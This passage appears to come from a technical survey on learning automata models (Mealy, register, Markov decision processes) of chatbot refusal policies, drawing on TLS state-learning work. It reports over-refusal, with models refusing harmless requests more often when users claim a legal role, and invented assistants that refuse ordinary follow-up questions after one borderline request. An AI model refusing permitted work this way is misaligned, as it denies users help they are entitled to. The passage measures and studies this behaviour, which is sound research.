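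Some conflicts have causes other than the alphabet. One TLS server in the 2015 study, miTLS, seemed random because it was slow. Its replies sometimes arrived after the mapper had timed out, and the mapper matched them to the next message. A longer timeout solved the problem. *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) reports more of these conflicts when learning from servers over the internet. A website may distribute connections among machines with different software, much as a chatbot may route some conversations to another model. When a reply contradicted an earlier one, the learner repeated the query seven times and kept the most frequent reply. Learning finished for only 22% of the servers that supported TLS.

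With a chatbot, it therefore makes sense to rule out other causes before splitting a symbol. The experimenter can first have the judge relabel the two conflicting replies, in case one label was wrong, and check the log for a change of model. The experimenter can then repeat each conversation word for word. If the replies to the same wording vary, the assistant's randomness is at least part of the explanation. If the two wordings consistently get different replies, the symbol covers messages that the assistant treats differently, and splitting it should help.

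### Two refusals with different consequences

A coarse symbol can hide details, as an example with an invented assistant shows. The assistant receives three requests: a letter of complaint to a neighbour (l), the dosing question from earlier (d), and a threatening letter to the neighbour (t).

| State | Input l | Input d | Input t |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, new conversation | answered, stay in N | refused, stay in N | refused, go to T |
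| T, threat requested | refused, stay in T | refused, stay in T | refused, stay in T |

In a new conversation, the assistant refuses both d and t, so an experimenter might reasonably combine them into one symbol r, "borderline request". If the mapper always sends the dosing question for r, the learner finds a one-state machine that answers l and refuses r. If the mapper always sends the request for a threat, the learner finds a two-state machine, which predicts that the assistant will refuse the complaint after any borderline request. Each machine matches every reply the learner could get through its mapper, so more testing with that mapper would not expose the mistake.

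A mapper that chooses between d and t at random does expose it. The sequence r, l then ends in an answer on some runs and a refusal on others. The complaint request has the same text each time, so the difference must come from the earlier message, even though the assistant refused both d and t. The heartbeat in GnuTLS also had a delayed effect, which appeared only at the Finished message. An experimenter who checks for conflicts only in the reply to the combined symbol would miss both effects.

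After the split, the learner finds the right machine, but its table grows from six cells for the one-state machine with two symbols to 21 for the correct machine with three. In the TLS study, the researchers also learned GnuTLS 3.3.12 with a fuller set of messages. They found nine states instead of seven, but needed 1,573 membership queries instead of 456 and 4,126 tests instead of 1,347.

For a chatbot, the number of symbols grows quickly because the distinctions multiply. Four topics, three levels of severity and two stated purposes make 24 symbols, and a second language makes 48. The number of tests grows much faster than the number of queries. For a policy with ten states, going from 12 to 24 symbols roughly doubles the query limit for L#, but raises the number of test sequences that allow for two extra states from 18,850 to 144,250, before the tester adds any suffixes.

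Maehren and colleagues dealt with this by starting with a small alphabet. They first scanned each server for supported features and removed the symbols it couldn't use. Then they learned a machine with just the messages of a normal handshake, and added rarer and malformed messages in stages, up to 60 symbols. The learner stored all earlier replies and could answer over 97% of its later queries from them, largely because it also detected when a connection was beyond recovery. A chatbot experiment could begin the same way, with one symbol per topic, and split a symbol only when a conflict requires it. Transcripts from before the split remain useful because the experimenter still has the exact messages and can assign each to its new symbol.

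### Choosing the messages

The kind of help a user wants may matter more for defining the symbols than topic, the most obvious basis. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The model always complied with 263 of the rewritten requests. A symbol that covers both explanations and instructions on a topic would therefore produce conflicts almost immediately.

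The experimenter needs a definition of severity that applies the same way to every topic. Jordan's main experiment has one for a narrow family of requests. The small request asks the model which institution of a certain kind it thinks deserves a particular criticism. The large one asks it to rank every institution of that kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagrees. The two levels differ only in these added demands, so a difference in the replies is easy to interpret.

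The invented assistant in the previous section answers more often when given a professional context, but stating a purpose can also make a model refuse more. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small open models on 1,000 requests that sound harmful but are not, with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer". The legal role significantly increased refusals in three of the models, while the fourth almost never refused. On paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments in English, claiming to work for a supreme court raised the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.8% to 69.0%.

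Language can change the size of this effect. For Apertus 8B, another of the four models, the same claim raised the refusal rate for the judgments from 1.1% to 19.3% in French, but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. Purpose and language should therefore be separate features of the alphabet, at least until tests show that they don't matter for a given assistant. Kucherenko and colleagues put the role and the request in the same message, which makes "request with a legal role" one symbol. If the role instead comes in its own message, as in the earlier examples, the learner can find out whether the assistant still takes it into account several turns later.

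The experimenter must also decide whether a symbol stands for one fixed wording or for a random choice among paraphrases. Kucherenko and colleagues found that the exact phrasing of the role made no significant difference, but other changes of wording can. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models judging whether a text was offensive tended to refuse more when the prompt didn't force them to answer. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time under such prompts. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the choice of prompt made little or no difference.

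A fixed wording makes conflicts rarer and learning less work, but the machine then applies only to those sentences. Paraphrases show whether it applies more widely, but the replies vary. Repeating one wording many times is a poor substitute for paraphrasing. Jordan ran each of 60 similar requests ten times in each condition and found that most of the variation in the effect came from real differences between the requests. A reasonable compromise is to learn the machine with one wording per symbol and use other wordings in the tests. Any disagreement then means either that the machine is missing a state or that a symbol should be split, and repeating the failed test with the original wording shows which.

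Sometimes it is best to leave a message out of the alphabet. OpenSSL 1.0.1j saved up heartbeat requests during the handshake and answered them all afterwards, so each additional request created a new state and the machine would have been infinite. De Ruiter and Poll therefore removed the heartbeat from the alphabet. An assistant that counts borderline requests without limit would cause the same problem. Removing those requests would fix it, but the learned machine would then not show how the assistant responds to them.

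Maehren and colleagues added an unusual symbol that closes the connection and opens a new one. TLS servers can remember earlier sessions, so opening a new connection after a complete handshake led to a new starting state in which the client could resume the old session. Many states then appeared twice, which made learning much slower. For a chatbot with memory across conversations, a symbol for "open a new conversation" would show whether a refusal carries over, but the learner would need a stronger reset, such as a new account.

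### Choosing the reply labels

With two labels, the judge only has to decide whether the assistant complied. A third label, "partial", separates a cautious summary from a flat refusal. Jordan's judges had a fourth, "clarify", for replies that ask the user for more information. It helps in learning states because a question such as "Are you a clinician?" suggests that the next message will matter. Jordan also logged blocks by the provider's classifier separately from the model's own refusals.

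Labels that are too coarse do less damage than input symbols that are too coarse. If an assistant behaves like a Mealy machine with four labels, it still does after the experimenter merges two of them, because the state and the input still determine the label. The new machine may have fewer states, but it is correct for the remaining labels. Merging two inputs, however, can make the machine wrong, as in the threatening letter example. Labels are also easier to change, because the judge can relabel the stored replies, whereas splitting an input may require new conversations.

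Fine labels can reveal differences that coarse ones miss. Maehren and colleagues recorded how the server closed the connection as well as the messages it sent. On two websites, one kind of malformed message led to an error message and another led only to an abrupt disconnection. An attacker can use this difference to decrypt data. The researchers would have missed it if they had used one symbol for all malformed messages or one label for all failures.

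More labels give the judge more borderline cases to get wrong, and in L# a wrong label can permanently add a false state to the learned machine. If a judge mislabeled one reply in 20 (an invented rate), 480 queries with one label each would contain about 24 errors, any of which could split a state. A later section covers how often judges agree and how a learner can tolerate their errors.

Jordan uses two judges and counts a reply as complied only if both say so, so any disagreement counts as not complied. This works well for comparing average rates because every conversation is kept. But a state machine learned from these labels would group partial answers, requests for clarification and disputed replies with refusals, so the experimenter should also store both judges' original labels.

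### What a protocol has and a conversation lacks

Any two programmers can check whether a packet is a ChangeCipherSpec message because the TLS specification defines one, but no document defines which sentences count as a dosing question. Jordan had pairs of language models sort requests into those for something usable and those for an opinion or explanation. One pair agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 requests. Another pair, from different companies, agreed on only 75.9% of a smaller set of requests that models had sometimes refused and sometimes not. The boundaries between categories are therefore uncertain for the kind of request a refusal experiment needs. Two experimenters could use the same symbol names and still learn different machines of the same assistant.

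A language model can do the sorting. In AgentEval, by Lin and colleagues, a model gives the same label to three ways of asking for a booking reference. *ATLAS* also has a language model propose the symbols, as a later section describes. This saves work, but it makes the boundaries between symbols depend on which model is used. To make a result reproducible, an experimenter would have to publish the actual messages, the rules for choosing among them and the judge's instructions.

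The specification also makes the finished TLS diagram easier to evaluate. It allows variation, especially in error messages, and all nine implementations had different state machines. But de Ruiter and Poll could treat any superfluous state in a security protocol as undesirable and worth investigating, and for GnuTLS they could read the source code to find the cause. An extra state in a refusal policy may be intentional. The assistant in the example might be right to refuse the complaint letter after a request for a threat, since the user could be seeking a milder version of the threat. The learned machine would show a reviewer that the refusal happens and which message triggers it, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether the assistant should refuse.

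## Register automata: policies that remember which request was refused

The assistant in the threatening letter example refused everything after one request. A narrower rule is also plausible, in which the assistant keeps refusing any topic it has refused once but treats other topics normally. A Mealy machine needs separate states for separate topics to follow this rule, and users can bring up any topic. A register automaton is a state machine that can also store data values and compare later values with them, so it does not need separate states for each topic.

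### One register and an equality test

In this invented example, each message has a kind and a topic. We write o(t) for an ordinary question about topic t and r(t) for a borderline request about it. The assistant always refuses borderline requests. It answers ordinary questions unless they are about the topic of the latest borderline request. The automaton has two locations, which are the nodes of its diagram, and one register x, which stores a topic. Its full state is the location and the stored topic.

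| Location | Message | Condition | Reply | Register | Next location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, nothing refused | o(p) | none | answered | empty | E |
| E, nothing refused | r(p) | none | refused | store p in x | M |
| M, topic stored | o(p) | p = x | refused | keep x | M |
| M, topic stored | o(p) | p ≠ x | answered | keep x | M |
| M, topic stored | r(p) | none | refused | store p in x | M |

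Suppose a user asks an ordinary question about medication and the assistant answers it. The user then makes a borderline request about medication, which the assistant refuses, so x now holds "medication". The assistant still answers a question about tax, because "tax" differs from the value in x. But when the user repeats the original question about medication, the assistant refuses it.

Another conversation shows the limits of a single register. The user makes a borderline request about medication and then one about locks, and the assistant refuses both. The second refusal replaces "medication" with "locks" in x. The assistant then answers an ordinary question about medication but refuses one about locks. An assistant that followed the one-sentence rule exactly would refuse both questions. It would need a register for every refused topic, so no fixed number of registers is enough for conversations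 of unlimited length. This conversation can therefore test whether an assistant remembers more than its latest refusal.

A finite machine for the one-register policy needs one state for "nothing refused" and one for each topic that x might hold, which makes 13 states for 12 topics. If the assistant remembers every refused topic, the machine needs a state for each possible set of refused topics, or 4,096 states. Even for the simpler policy, the L# limit from earlier is 4,621 queries for 12 topics and 31,981 for 24, with counterexamples of up to 20 messages. A machine learned with 24 topics would predict nothing about a 25th. The register automaton has the same five arrows for any number of topics.

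### How the learner discovers that a value matters

SL*, an algorithm in the RALib software library for learning register automata, generalizes L* by replacing membership queries with tree queries (Garhewal, Vaandrager and colleagues, 2020, *Grey-Box Learning of Register Automata*). A tree query combines a history that has specific topics with a continuation whose topics are left blank. The learner runs one conversation for each pattern of equal and unequal topics that could fill the blanks.

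For example, after the history r(1), the learner tries two cases of the continuation o(p), where numbers stand for topics. The assistant refuses o(1) and answers o(2), so its reply depends on whether p equals the earlier topic. The learner records this in a symbolic decision tree, a small diagram that branches on such comparisons and has the replies at its ends. Because the tree compares p with topic 1, the automaton must store that topic after r(1).

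After the history o(1), the assistant answers both o(1) and o(2). The tree for this history has no branch, so the automaton has nothing to store. Because the two trees differ, r(1) and o(1) lead to different locations. These four short conversations reveal a register, the condition that uses it and a new location.

A stored value may not matter immediately. Suppose a variant of the assistant always answers the first ordinary question after a refusal and applies the rule only from the next one. After r(1), the continuation o(p) doesn't reveal that topic 1 matters. After r(1), o(2), the same continuation reveals it, because the assistant refuses o(1) and answers o(3). The automaton can have topic 1 in a register by then only if it stored the topic earlier and kept it. The learner therefore goes back to r(1) and tries the longer continuation o(p₁), o(p₂), which reveals the dependence. Dierl,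 Fiterau-Brostean and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Tree-based Register Automata Learning (Extended Version with Appendices)*, call the condition behind this step register closedness, which requires every old value that matters after a message to already count as worth storing before it.

Their algorithm, SLλ, sorts histories with a classification tree instead of a full table, so it runs a continuation only where it might separate two histories. It also builds continuations one message at a time to keep them short. Their worked example is a stack with room for two numbers, where "pop" succeeds only if it names the number on top. At one stage, the learner's proposal correctly limits the number of pushes but predicts that every pop fails. The sequence push(0), pop(0) is a counterexample. Since pop(0) succeeds after push(0) and pop(1) doesn't, the learner adds a register and splits the arrow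 for "pop" in two.

The learner had missed this because it had tried popping only numbers that weren't on the stack. Random tests of a chatbot could fail in the same way. Suppose a tester draws two messages at random, each equally likely to be a borderline request or an ordinary question, and equally likely to be about any of 50 topics. Only one conversation in 200 will consist of a borderline request followed by an ordinary question on the same topic. If the second message repeats the first one's topic half the time, the share rises to one in eight, so the tests should reuse topics deliberately.

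### The cost of each extra register

Tree queries take more conversations as continuations get longer. After a history with one topic, a continuation with one blank takes two conversations, two blanks take five, three take 15 and four take 52. The number also grows with the number of topics in the history, so after three different topics, two blanks take 17 conversations rather than five.

For an automaton with n locations, t arrows, at most r registers at any location and counterexamples of at most m messages, Dierl and colleagues prove that SLλ needs on the order of

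t² · nʳ + t · m · n · mᵐ

membership queries, and on the order of t equivalence queries. The first term comes from sorting histories. The number of registers is in the exponent, so with ten locations each extra register multiplies this term by ten. The second term comes from analysing counterexamples, and it makes short ones valuable: mᵐ is 256 for four messages and about 16.8 million for eight. For SL*, the bound on equivalence queries and the first term each have an additional factor of r. These are worst-case bounds that leave out constant factors, so they show how the cost can grow but don't predict the size of an experiment.

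A related bound applies to nominal automata, which have infinitely many states but treat states that differ only in their data values as one family. The refused-topic policy then has two families, one for the state where nothing is stored and one for all the states where some topic is. Zhou (2024), in *Query Learning Bounds for Advice and Nominal Automata*, proves that n^O(k)/kᵏ queries are enough for n families whose states each depend on at most k values. For a fixed k, this is polynomial in n. The previous bound grew at least as fast as n factorial and also depended on the length of the counterexamples. Zhou's result limits only the number of queries, so choosing each query may still take an impractical amount of computation.

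Experiments show that the number of registers alone is a poor predictor of how many tests a learner needs. In *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning*, Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) report that the learner SLλ needed 57 tests to learn a queue with eight registers. It needed 7.8 million tests to learn an automaton that accepts palindromes of up to 12 values, which has six registers and 364 locations. The palindrome automaton has to keep several values for later comparisons, whereas each value stored in the queue matters only until it leaves.

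A learner that can look inside the system can learn from far fewer inputs. Garhewal and colleagues tracked how Python programs used each input value, so that every test also revealed which comparisons the program had made. This reduced the number of inputs by almost two orders of magnitude. An outsider can't do this with a chatbot, but a developer could do it with a filter written as ordinary code.

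### Fewer tests on five DTLS servers

The main contribution of Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues is SLλ₌, an extension of SLλ for systems that compare values only for equality. It uses earlier results to choose the values in a continuation. Suppose the learner has found that two histories differ when both messages of a continuation repeat a stored topic. To compare a third history with them, SLλ would try all the patterns again, which takes 17 conversations if that history contains three different topics. SLλ₌ tries only the pattern that worked before, which takes one conversation. It still tries several patterns when looking for a new register or condition, because a single pattern could miss them.

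The researchers compared the three algorithms on servers for DTLS, a version of TLS for connections that may lose or reorder packets. The data value was the epoch, a number in each message that identifies the current encryption keys. These are the numbers of tests for four of the five servers:

| Server | SL* | SLλ | SLλ₌ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mbed TLS 2.26.0 | 3,302 | 1,406 | 560 |
| OpenSSL 1.1.1k | 3,728 | 3,257 | 653 |
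| Pion 2.0.9 | 3,662 | 3,680 | 683 |
| Scandium 2.6.2 | 3,061 | 1,192 | 457 |

On the fifth server, WolfSSL 5.7.6, SL* needed 3,320 tests, SLλ needed 1,418, and the extension needed substantially fewer still. For OpenSSL, the learning time fell from 44.1 minutes with SL* to 36.5 with SLλ and 7.3 with the extension. SLλ and the extension learned models of the same size on every server, while SL* learned slightly larger ones on three.

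These counts leave out most of the search for counterexamples. The researchers gave each learner the same counterexample, a complete handshake, and stopped when its model included that handshake. Someone testing a chatbot would not have such a sequence at the start.

The extension has the same worst-case bound as SLλ. It saves most when a stored value stays relevant, as in DTLS, where many later messages must carry the right epoch. It saved nothing on the queue. The refused-topic policy resembles DTLS because the stored topic affects every later question until another refusal replaces it, so the extension should help there too, though no one has tried it on a chatbot.

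### Testing a value without storing it

Some rules depend on a value in the current message but never compare it with an earlier value. For example, an assistant might answer a dosing question only if the patient is at least 18. A symbolic Mealy automaton can express this rule with arrows labelled "age below 18" and "age 18 or over", so it doesn't need a separate symbol for each age. It has states like any Mealy machine but no registers.

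*Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns such machines from a finite sample of inputs and adds to the sample whenever a counterexample shows that a label is wrong. For numbers, the algorithm can place each boundary at the lowest value it has seen on the upper side. If the assistant refuses at age 12 and answers at 40, the algorithm first predicts refusals up to 39. A counterexample at age 18 then moves the boundary to 18, which is correct. The paper proves an upper limit on equivalence queries that grows linearly with the number of states, while the limit for an earlier algorithm of this kind was quadratic.

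A symbolic Mealy automaton has no registers, so it can check whether the current topic is medication, but not whether it is the topic the assistant refused earlier. It would still need one state per topic to represent the refused-topic policy. But it is the simpler choice for rules about age, dose or message length, and it avoids a search for unneeded registers.

### What a chatbot might remember

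A register could also store something other than a topic, such as a person's name or the role a user claimed. An assistant might refuse to discuss a named person's private life and then refuse harmless questions about the same person. If a user claims to be a nurse and later a teacher, a register containing "nurse" would let the automaton respond differently to the contradiction.

The value can also come from the assistant. Suppose it refuses to give a dose but offers to explain the side effects, and the user replies, "Yes, please." Whether the assistant complies may depend on what it offered. The mapper would then have to extract the offer from the assistant's message and treat it as a data value. Dierl and colleagues note that earlier work has extended register automata to systems with inputs and outputs, but the wording of a chatbot's offer would vary from run to run.

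Registers can also hold numbers that the automaton compares by size. For example, an assistant might refuse anything at least as severe as the mildest request it has refused so far. A single register that stores the lowest refused severity can express this rule, if the experimenter can rate severity on a scale.

Customer-service agents may be the easiest place to start, because many of their data values, such as booking references, can be checked for equality exactly. This comparison is much harder for most chatbots. An experimenter could ask an airline agent to cancel one booking, get a refusal, and then test whether the agent treats later requests about that booking differently from requests about another.

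### When equality is a judgement

The algorithms assume that only the pattern of equal and unequal values matters. Consistently replacing each topic in a conversation with another must leave the replies unchanged, so the learner can try one unused topic and draw conclusions about all unused topics. An assistant that is strict about medication and relaxed about gardening violates this assumption, even if everyone agrees on which topics are equal. The experimenter can make a few topics into constants that the automaton recognizes by name, but each constant adds cases to test, and naming every topic would reduce the automaton to a finite machine. It may be better to group topics by how strictly the assistant treats them in new conversations, with a separate message kind for each group.

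Equality also has to be transitive, so if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. Topic similarity isn't transitive. A judge might consider sleeping tablets and painkillers the same topic, and painkillers and anaesthetics the same topic, but not sleeping tablets and anaesthetics. A new value can equal at most one of three different stored values, which gives four cases, but it can be similar to any combination of them, which gives eight. The definition of a register automaton that Dierl and colleagues use allows relations other than equality, so "similar to x" could serve as a condition, but the shortcuts that make SLλ and its extension fast are specific to equality.

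The experimenter and the assistant may disagree about whether two topics are similar. If the experimenter regards them as different but the assistant treats them as one, the assistant will refuse a question that the learner expected to be unaffected. The learner then builds a condition from this reply as if it were exact. Suppose each reply in a tree query has an independent 5% chance of being wrong for this reason (an invented rate). A query with five replies then has a 77% chance of being entirely correct, but one with 17 replies has only a 42% chance. A single error can lead the learner to add a register or location that doesn't exist. Using the extension reduces the number of replies that can go wrong, but the learner may then separate two histories because of a single wrong reply.

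The correctness proofs also require the behaviour to fall into finitely many classes when histories that differ only in their values are treated as the same. A real assistant's refusals may become gradually less likely as the topic moves away from the refused one. No automaton with equality tests would then match the assistant exactly, and a learner could keep adding locations as it found more counterexamples.

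*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical alternative. Its method uses a trained neural classifier only to label sequences of numbers, then searches for a small register automaton that fits the labels. It tests the automaton on new samples and accepts it only with a probabilistic guarantee of agreement with the classifier. With this approach, a few misjudged topics should lower the measured agreement instead of forcing the learner to add locations. However, the time the method takes to check whether the automaton's answers are stable under small changes to the input grows exponentially with the number of registers.

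The experimenter can also avoid most borderline comparisons during learning by using a fixed list of clearly unrelated topics, each with fixed wording. The experimenter then knows exactly whether two topics are the same, and the assistant is unlikely to judge differently. A separate experiment can use pairs of topics that vary in similarity to measure how far a refusal of one topic extends to others. A later section reports measured differences between the effects of related and unrelated refusals.

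Finally, the experimenter can test the register by learning the automaton from some topics and holding back the rest. If the assistant really compares each question with the topic it last refused, the same five arrows should predict its replies about the held-back topics just as well. Accuracy should drop on those topics if the automaton's predictions depend on the particular topics it learned from, such as medication and tax.

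## Random answers: learning when the same request is sometimes refused

The algorithms described so far assume that if the assistant gives a certain reply to a request, such as a refusal, it will give the same reply whenever that request follows the same history. But a language model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token.

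Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this randomness changes a refusal. The experiment used 876 harmful requests from two public test sets and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled the 70,080 replies as refused, partial or complied. These are the shares of requests that received more than one label:

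| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

These are small models, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones vary as much. The requests were also single messages in new conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how the variation changes over several turns.

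The variation was concentrated in certain requests. Among 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% got their most common label in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Each model also tended to be less consistent on the requests it answered more often. This makes a refusal policy harder to learn, because the borderline requests that reveal the most about its states are likely to get the most random replies.

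### Sampling, hardware and the judge

Temperature zero removes the random draws, yet 5% to 12% of requests still got different labels when repeated. Hardware probably explains some of this, because graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently from run to run. That difference can decide between two almost equally probable tokens, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. Llama gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests at this setting, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

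The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled all the replies at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were partly random too. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 requests, and the judge labelled the same text differently for nine of them. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of the 81 label changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero. For Llama, the judge's labels differed for one of 643 such requests.

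Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the replies of two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the replies, but they would have agreed on about 71% by chance because both labelled most replies as refused. Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The "partial" label was particularly unreliable. Haiku gave it to 3,954 replies, and Llama agreed on only 1,842 of them. If we count only the replies on which the judges agreed, the share of requests that changed label falls from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the difference as judge error, since this filter may also remove replies that really were borderline.

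An experimenter can separate these sources by having the judge relabel stored replies and by sending the same transcript to the model again. A random refusal stays in the transcript and can influence everything that follows, while a wrong label leaves the conversation unchanged. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (2023) uses the term "output noise" for disturbances that affect only the outputs the learner receives. A judge's error is output noise, but a random refusal is part of the behaviour the experimenter wants to learn.

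### Why L* fails on random answers

A hypothetical assistant ignores the history and refuses a borderline request r 80% of the time, so one state describes it completely. If L* tries r once after each of two histories, the replies differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. When they differ, L* records two states instead of one.

More data makes this worse. Three columns that end in r allow eight patterns of replies, so this assistant can appear to have up to eight states. A random reply will eventually contradict any machine L* proposes. L* then treats the contradiction as a counterexample and adds another column, which doubles the number of possible patterns.

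Even rare errors can make learning fail. The highest noise level tested in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) was 0.1%, and standard learners failed when repeated queries didn't filter out all the errors. At that level, a learner that checked its stored observations for conflicts learned some moderate to large machines that no version of the standard method could. By comparison, the label of a single Llama reply in Larsen's experiment differed from the majority of five in 1.3% of cases at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

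Repeating each query and keeping the most common label works for occasional judge errors, but it discards how often the assistant refuses. Suppose the assistant refuses a request 55% of the time after one history and 95% of the time after another. The majority label is "refused" in both cases, so L* merges the histories, although a user is nine times as likely to get an answer after the first.

Majority voting also mixes results from different conversations. If the script is r, c, r and the assistant sometimes answers the first r and sometimes refuses it, repeated runs reach the final r with two different histories. A history must therefore include the replies as well as the inputs.

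### States with probabilities

*L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) adapts L\* to Markov decision processes (MDPs) in an algorithm called L\*MDP. An MDP resembles a Mealy machine, but for each state and input it gives a probability distribution over the next states. Each state is labeled with the output an observer sees when the system enters it.

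In this invented example, the user only ever sends the borderline request r:

| State | Label | Reply to r |
|---|---|---|
| S | new conversation | 70% refused, go to G; 30% answered, go to P |
| G | refused | 90% refused, stay in G; 10% answered, go to P |
| P | answered | 20% refused, go to G; 80% answered, stay in P |

The assistant strongly tends to repeat its last decision, but this dependence appears only when we separate the conversations by the previous reply. The average refusal rate barely changes between turns, going from 70% on the first to 69% on the second and 68% on the third.

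L*MDP therefore works with traces, which list the inputs and outputs in order. In place of a membership query, it makes an output-distribution query: given a trace and one more input, what is the probability of each output? If M is the function that answers these queries, two traces t₁ and t₂ are equivalent when they end in the same output and

M(t₁ · v) = M(t₂ · v)

for every continuation v. A continuation can itself contain replies. For example, "r, refused, r" asks what happens to a second request if the assistant refuses the first. As in the Myhill–Nerode theorem, each class of equivalent traces becomes one state.

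The observation table looks much like the one for L*, but its cells hold probabilities. The table for the example starts with three rows:

| Trace | Next reply to r |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 70% refused, 30% answered |
| r, refused | 90% refused, 10% answered |
| r, answered | 20% refused, 80% answered |

The three rows differ, so each represents a separate state. Extending a trace by another request gives the second or third row again, depending on the reply, so the table is closed. Tappler and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finds the smallest correct MDP if it receives exact probabilities and correct answers to equivalence queries.

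### Learning from samples

Since a chatbot doesn't report its refusal probabilities, the practical version of L*MDP estimates them. It needs only to reset the system, send an input and observe the output. Each round works roughly as follows:

1. The learner groups traces with similar reply counts into states. If it has too little data about an input, it draws an arrow to a special state called "chaos".
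2. It looks for counterexamples by sending inputs that lead towards a randomly chosen state, with some random inputs mixed in. A reply that the proposed machine considers impossible is a counterexample. It also checks the reply frequencies in all its stored traces against the machine.
3. It collects more samples, choosing inputs that lead towards sequences it has rarely seen.

The learner skips the search for counterexamples while the "chaos" state is still reachable. It stops when that state is no longer reachable and nearly all traces, for example 99%, fit only one state each. The number of rounds also has a minimum and a maximum.

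Reaching a rare history can be slow because the learner chooses the messages but not the replies. In the example, the assistant answers both of the first two requests in 24% of conversations, so observing its third reply 185 times after this history would take about 770 conversations on average.

If the interface is stateless, the experimenter can take a shortcut by saving one transcript in which the assistant answered twice and sending it 185 times with the third request added. The result then applies only to the exact wording of that transcript, so it would be better to divide the 185 runs among several saved transcripts.

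### When two refusal rates differ

The learner must decide whether two sets of counts could come from the same state. The test it uses comes from Alergia, an algorithm that Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994. Suppose the assistant refused f₁ of n₁ requests after one history and f₂ of n₂ after another. The test declares the rates different if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

The formula is based on Hoeffding's inequality. With n independent observations, the probability that an observed rate is off by more than √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) is at most α. The right-hand side of the test adds the margins for the two rates. If the true rates are equal, the observed gap can exceed this sum only if at least one observed rate is off by more than its margin.

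With α = 0.05, the first factor is 1.36. After 100 conversations per history, the observed rates must differ by more than 27 percentage points. After 1,000, a gap of 8.6 points is enough. In the example, observed rates of 90% and 20% would be far enough apart with 16 conversations per history, while 90% and 70% would need 185. Even with 185, the test would detect a true gap of 20 points only about half the time, because the observed gap is about as likely to fall below the true one as above it.

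When the test finds no difference between histories, the learner provisionally treats them as equivalent, which can lead to contradictions. Suppose the observed refusal rates after three histories are 60%, 75% and 90%, with 185 conversations each. The test finds no difference between 75% and either of the other rates, but it does distinguish 60% from 90%. L*MDP starts with the history that has the most observations and groups every compatible history with it, so the history with the 75% rate may join either of the others, depending on which has more data.

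Tappler and colleagues add a stricter rule, under which two histories also count as different if some output appears after one and never after the other. This suits systems where certain outputs are impossible in certain states, but with refusals it would sometimes separate equivalent histories. Suppose the assistant answers a request 1% of the time after each of two equivalent histories. With 100 conversations each, there is a 46% chance that an answer appears after exactly one of them, which would lead the learner to separate them. The proof that L*MDP eventually finds the right machine doesn't use this rule, because the test of rates is sufficient with enough data. An experiment on refusals should probably leave it out as well.

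### Active learning against recorded runs

*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) extends Alergia to systems with inputs. Its passive learner, IoAlergia, arranges recorded runs in a tree whose nodes store how often each output followed each input. It merges two nodes if they have the same label and the test finds no difference between them or between their corresponding successors.

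Tappler and colleagues compared it with L*MDP on simulated systems whose true machines they knew. Both learners received about the same number of observed outputs. The distance in the table measures how much the learned machine's behaviour differs from the true machine's, giving less weight to later steps. A distance of 0 means the behaviour is identical.

| System | True states | States, L*MDP | States, IoAlergia | Distance, L*MDP | Distance, IoAlergia | Runs, L*MDP |
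|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a small map | 35 | 35 | 21 | 0.144 | 0.524 | 391,530 |
| Robot on a larger map | 72 | 72 | 31 | 0.112 | 0.576 | 515,950 |
| Coin-tossing protocol | 272 | 163 | 94 | 0.114 | 0.448 | 98,064 |
| Slot machine | 109 | 109 | 97 | 0.049 | 0.252 | 7,542,332 |

L*MDP was more accurate on all four. On the small map, the robot's best chance of reaching its goal within 11 steps was 96.2%. The L*MDP model gave 96.5%, and the IoAlergia model gave 23.1%. IoAlergia learned from runs with random inputs. This was not an unfair handicap, since its models were less accurate overall when it learned from the runs that L*MDP had chosen.

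The slot machine took the most data to learn because its states differ only slightly in their probabilities. With a looser stopping rule, L*MDP stopped after 1.6 million runs with the correct number of states, 109, but the distance was 0.163, more than three times as large as with the stricter rule. Finding the right number of states therefore doesn't show that the arrows are right. In the coin-tossing protocol, L*MDP missed 109 states, many of which it never reached because they were so improbable. A refusal policy could have similarly rare states.

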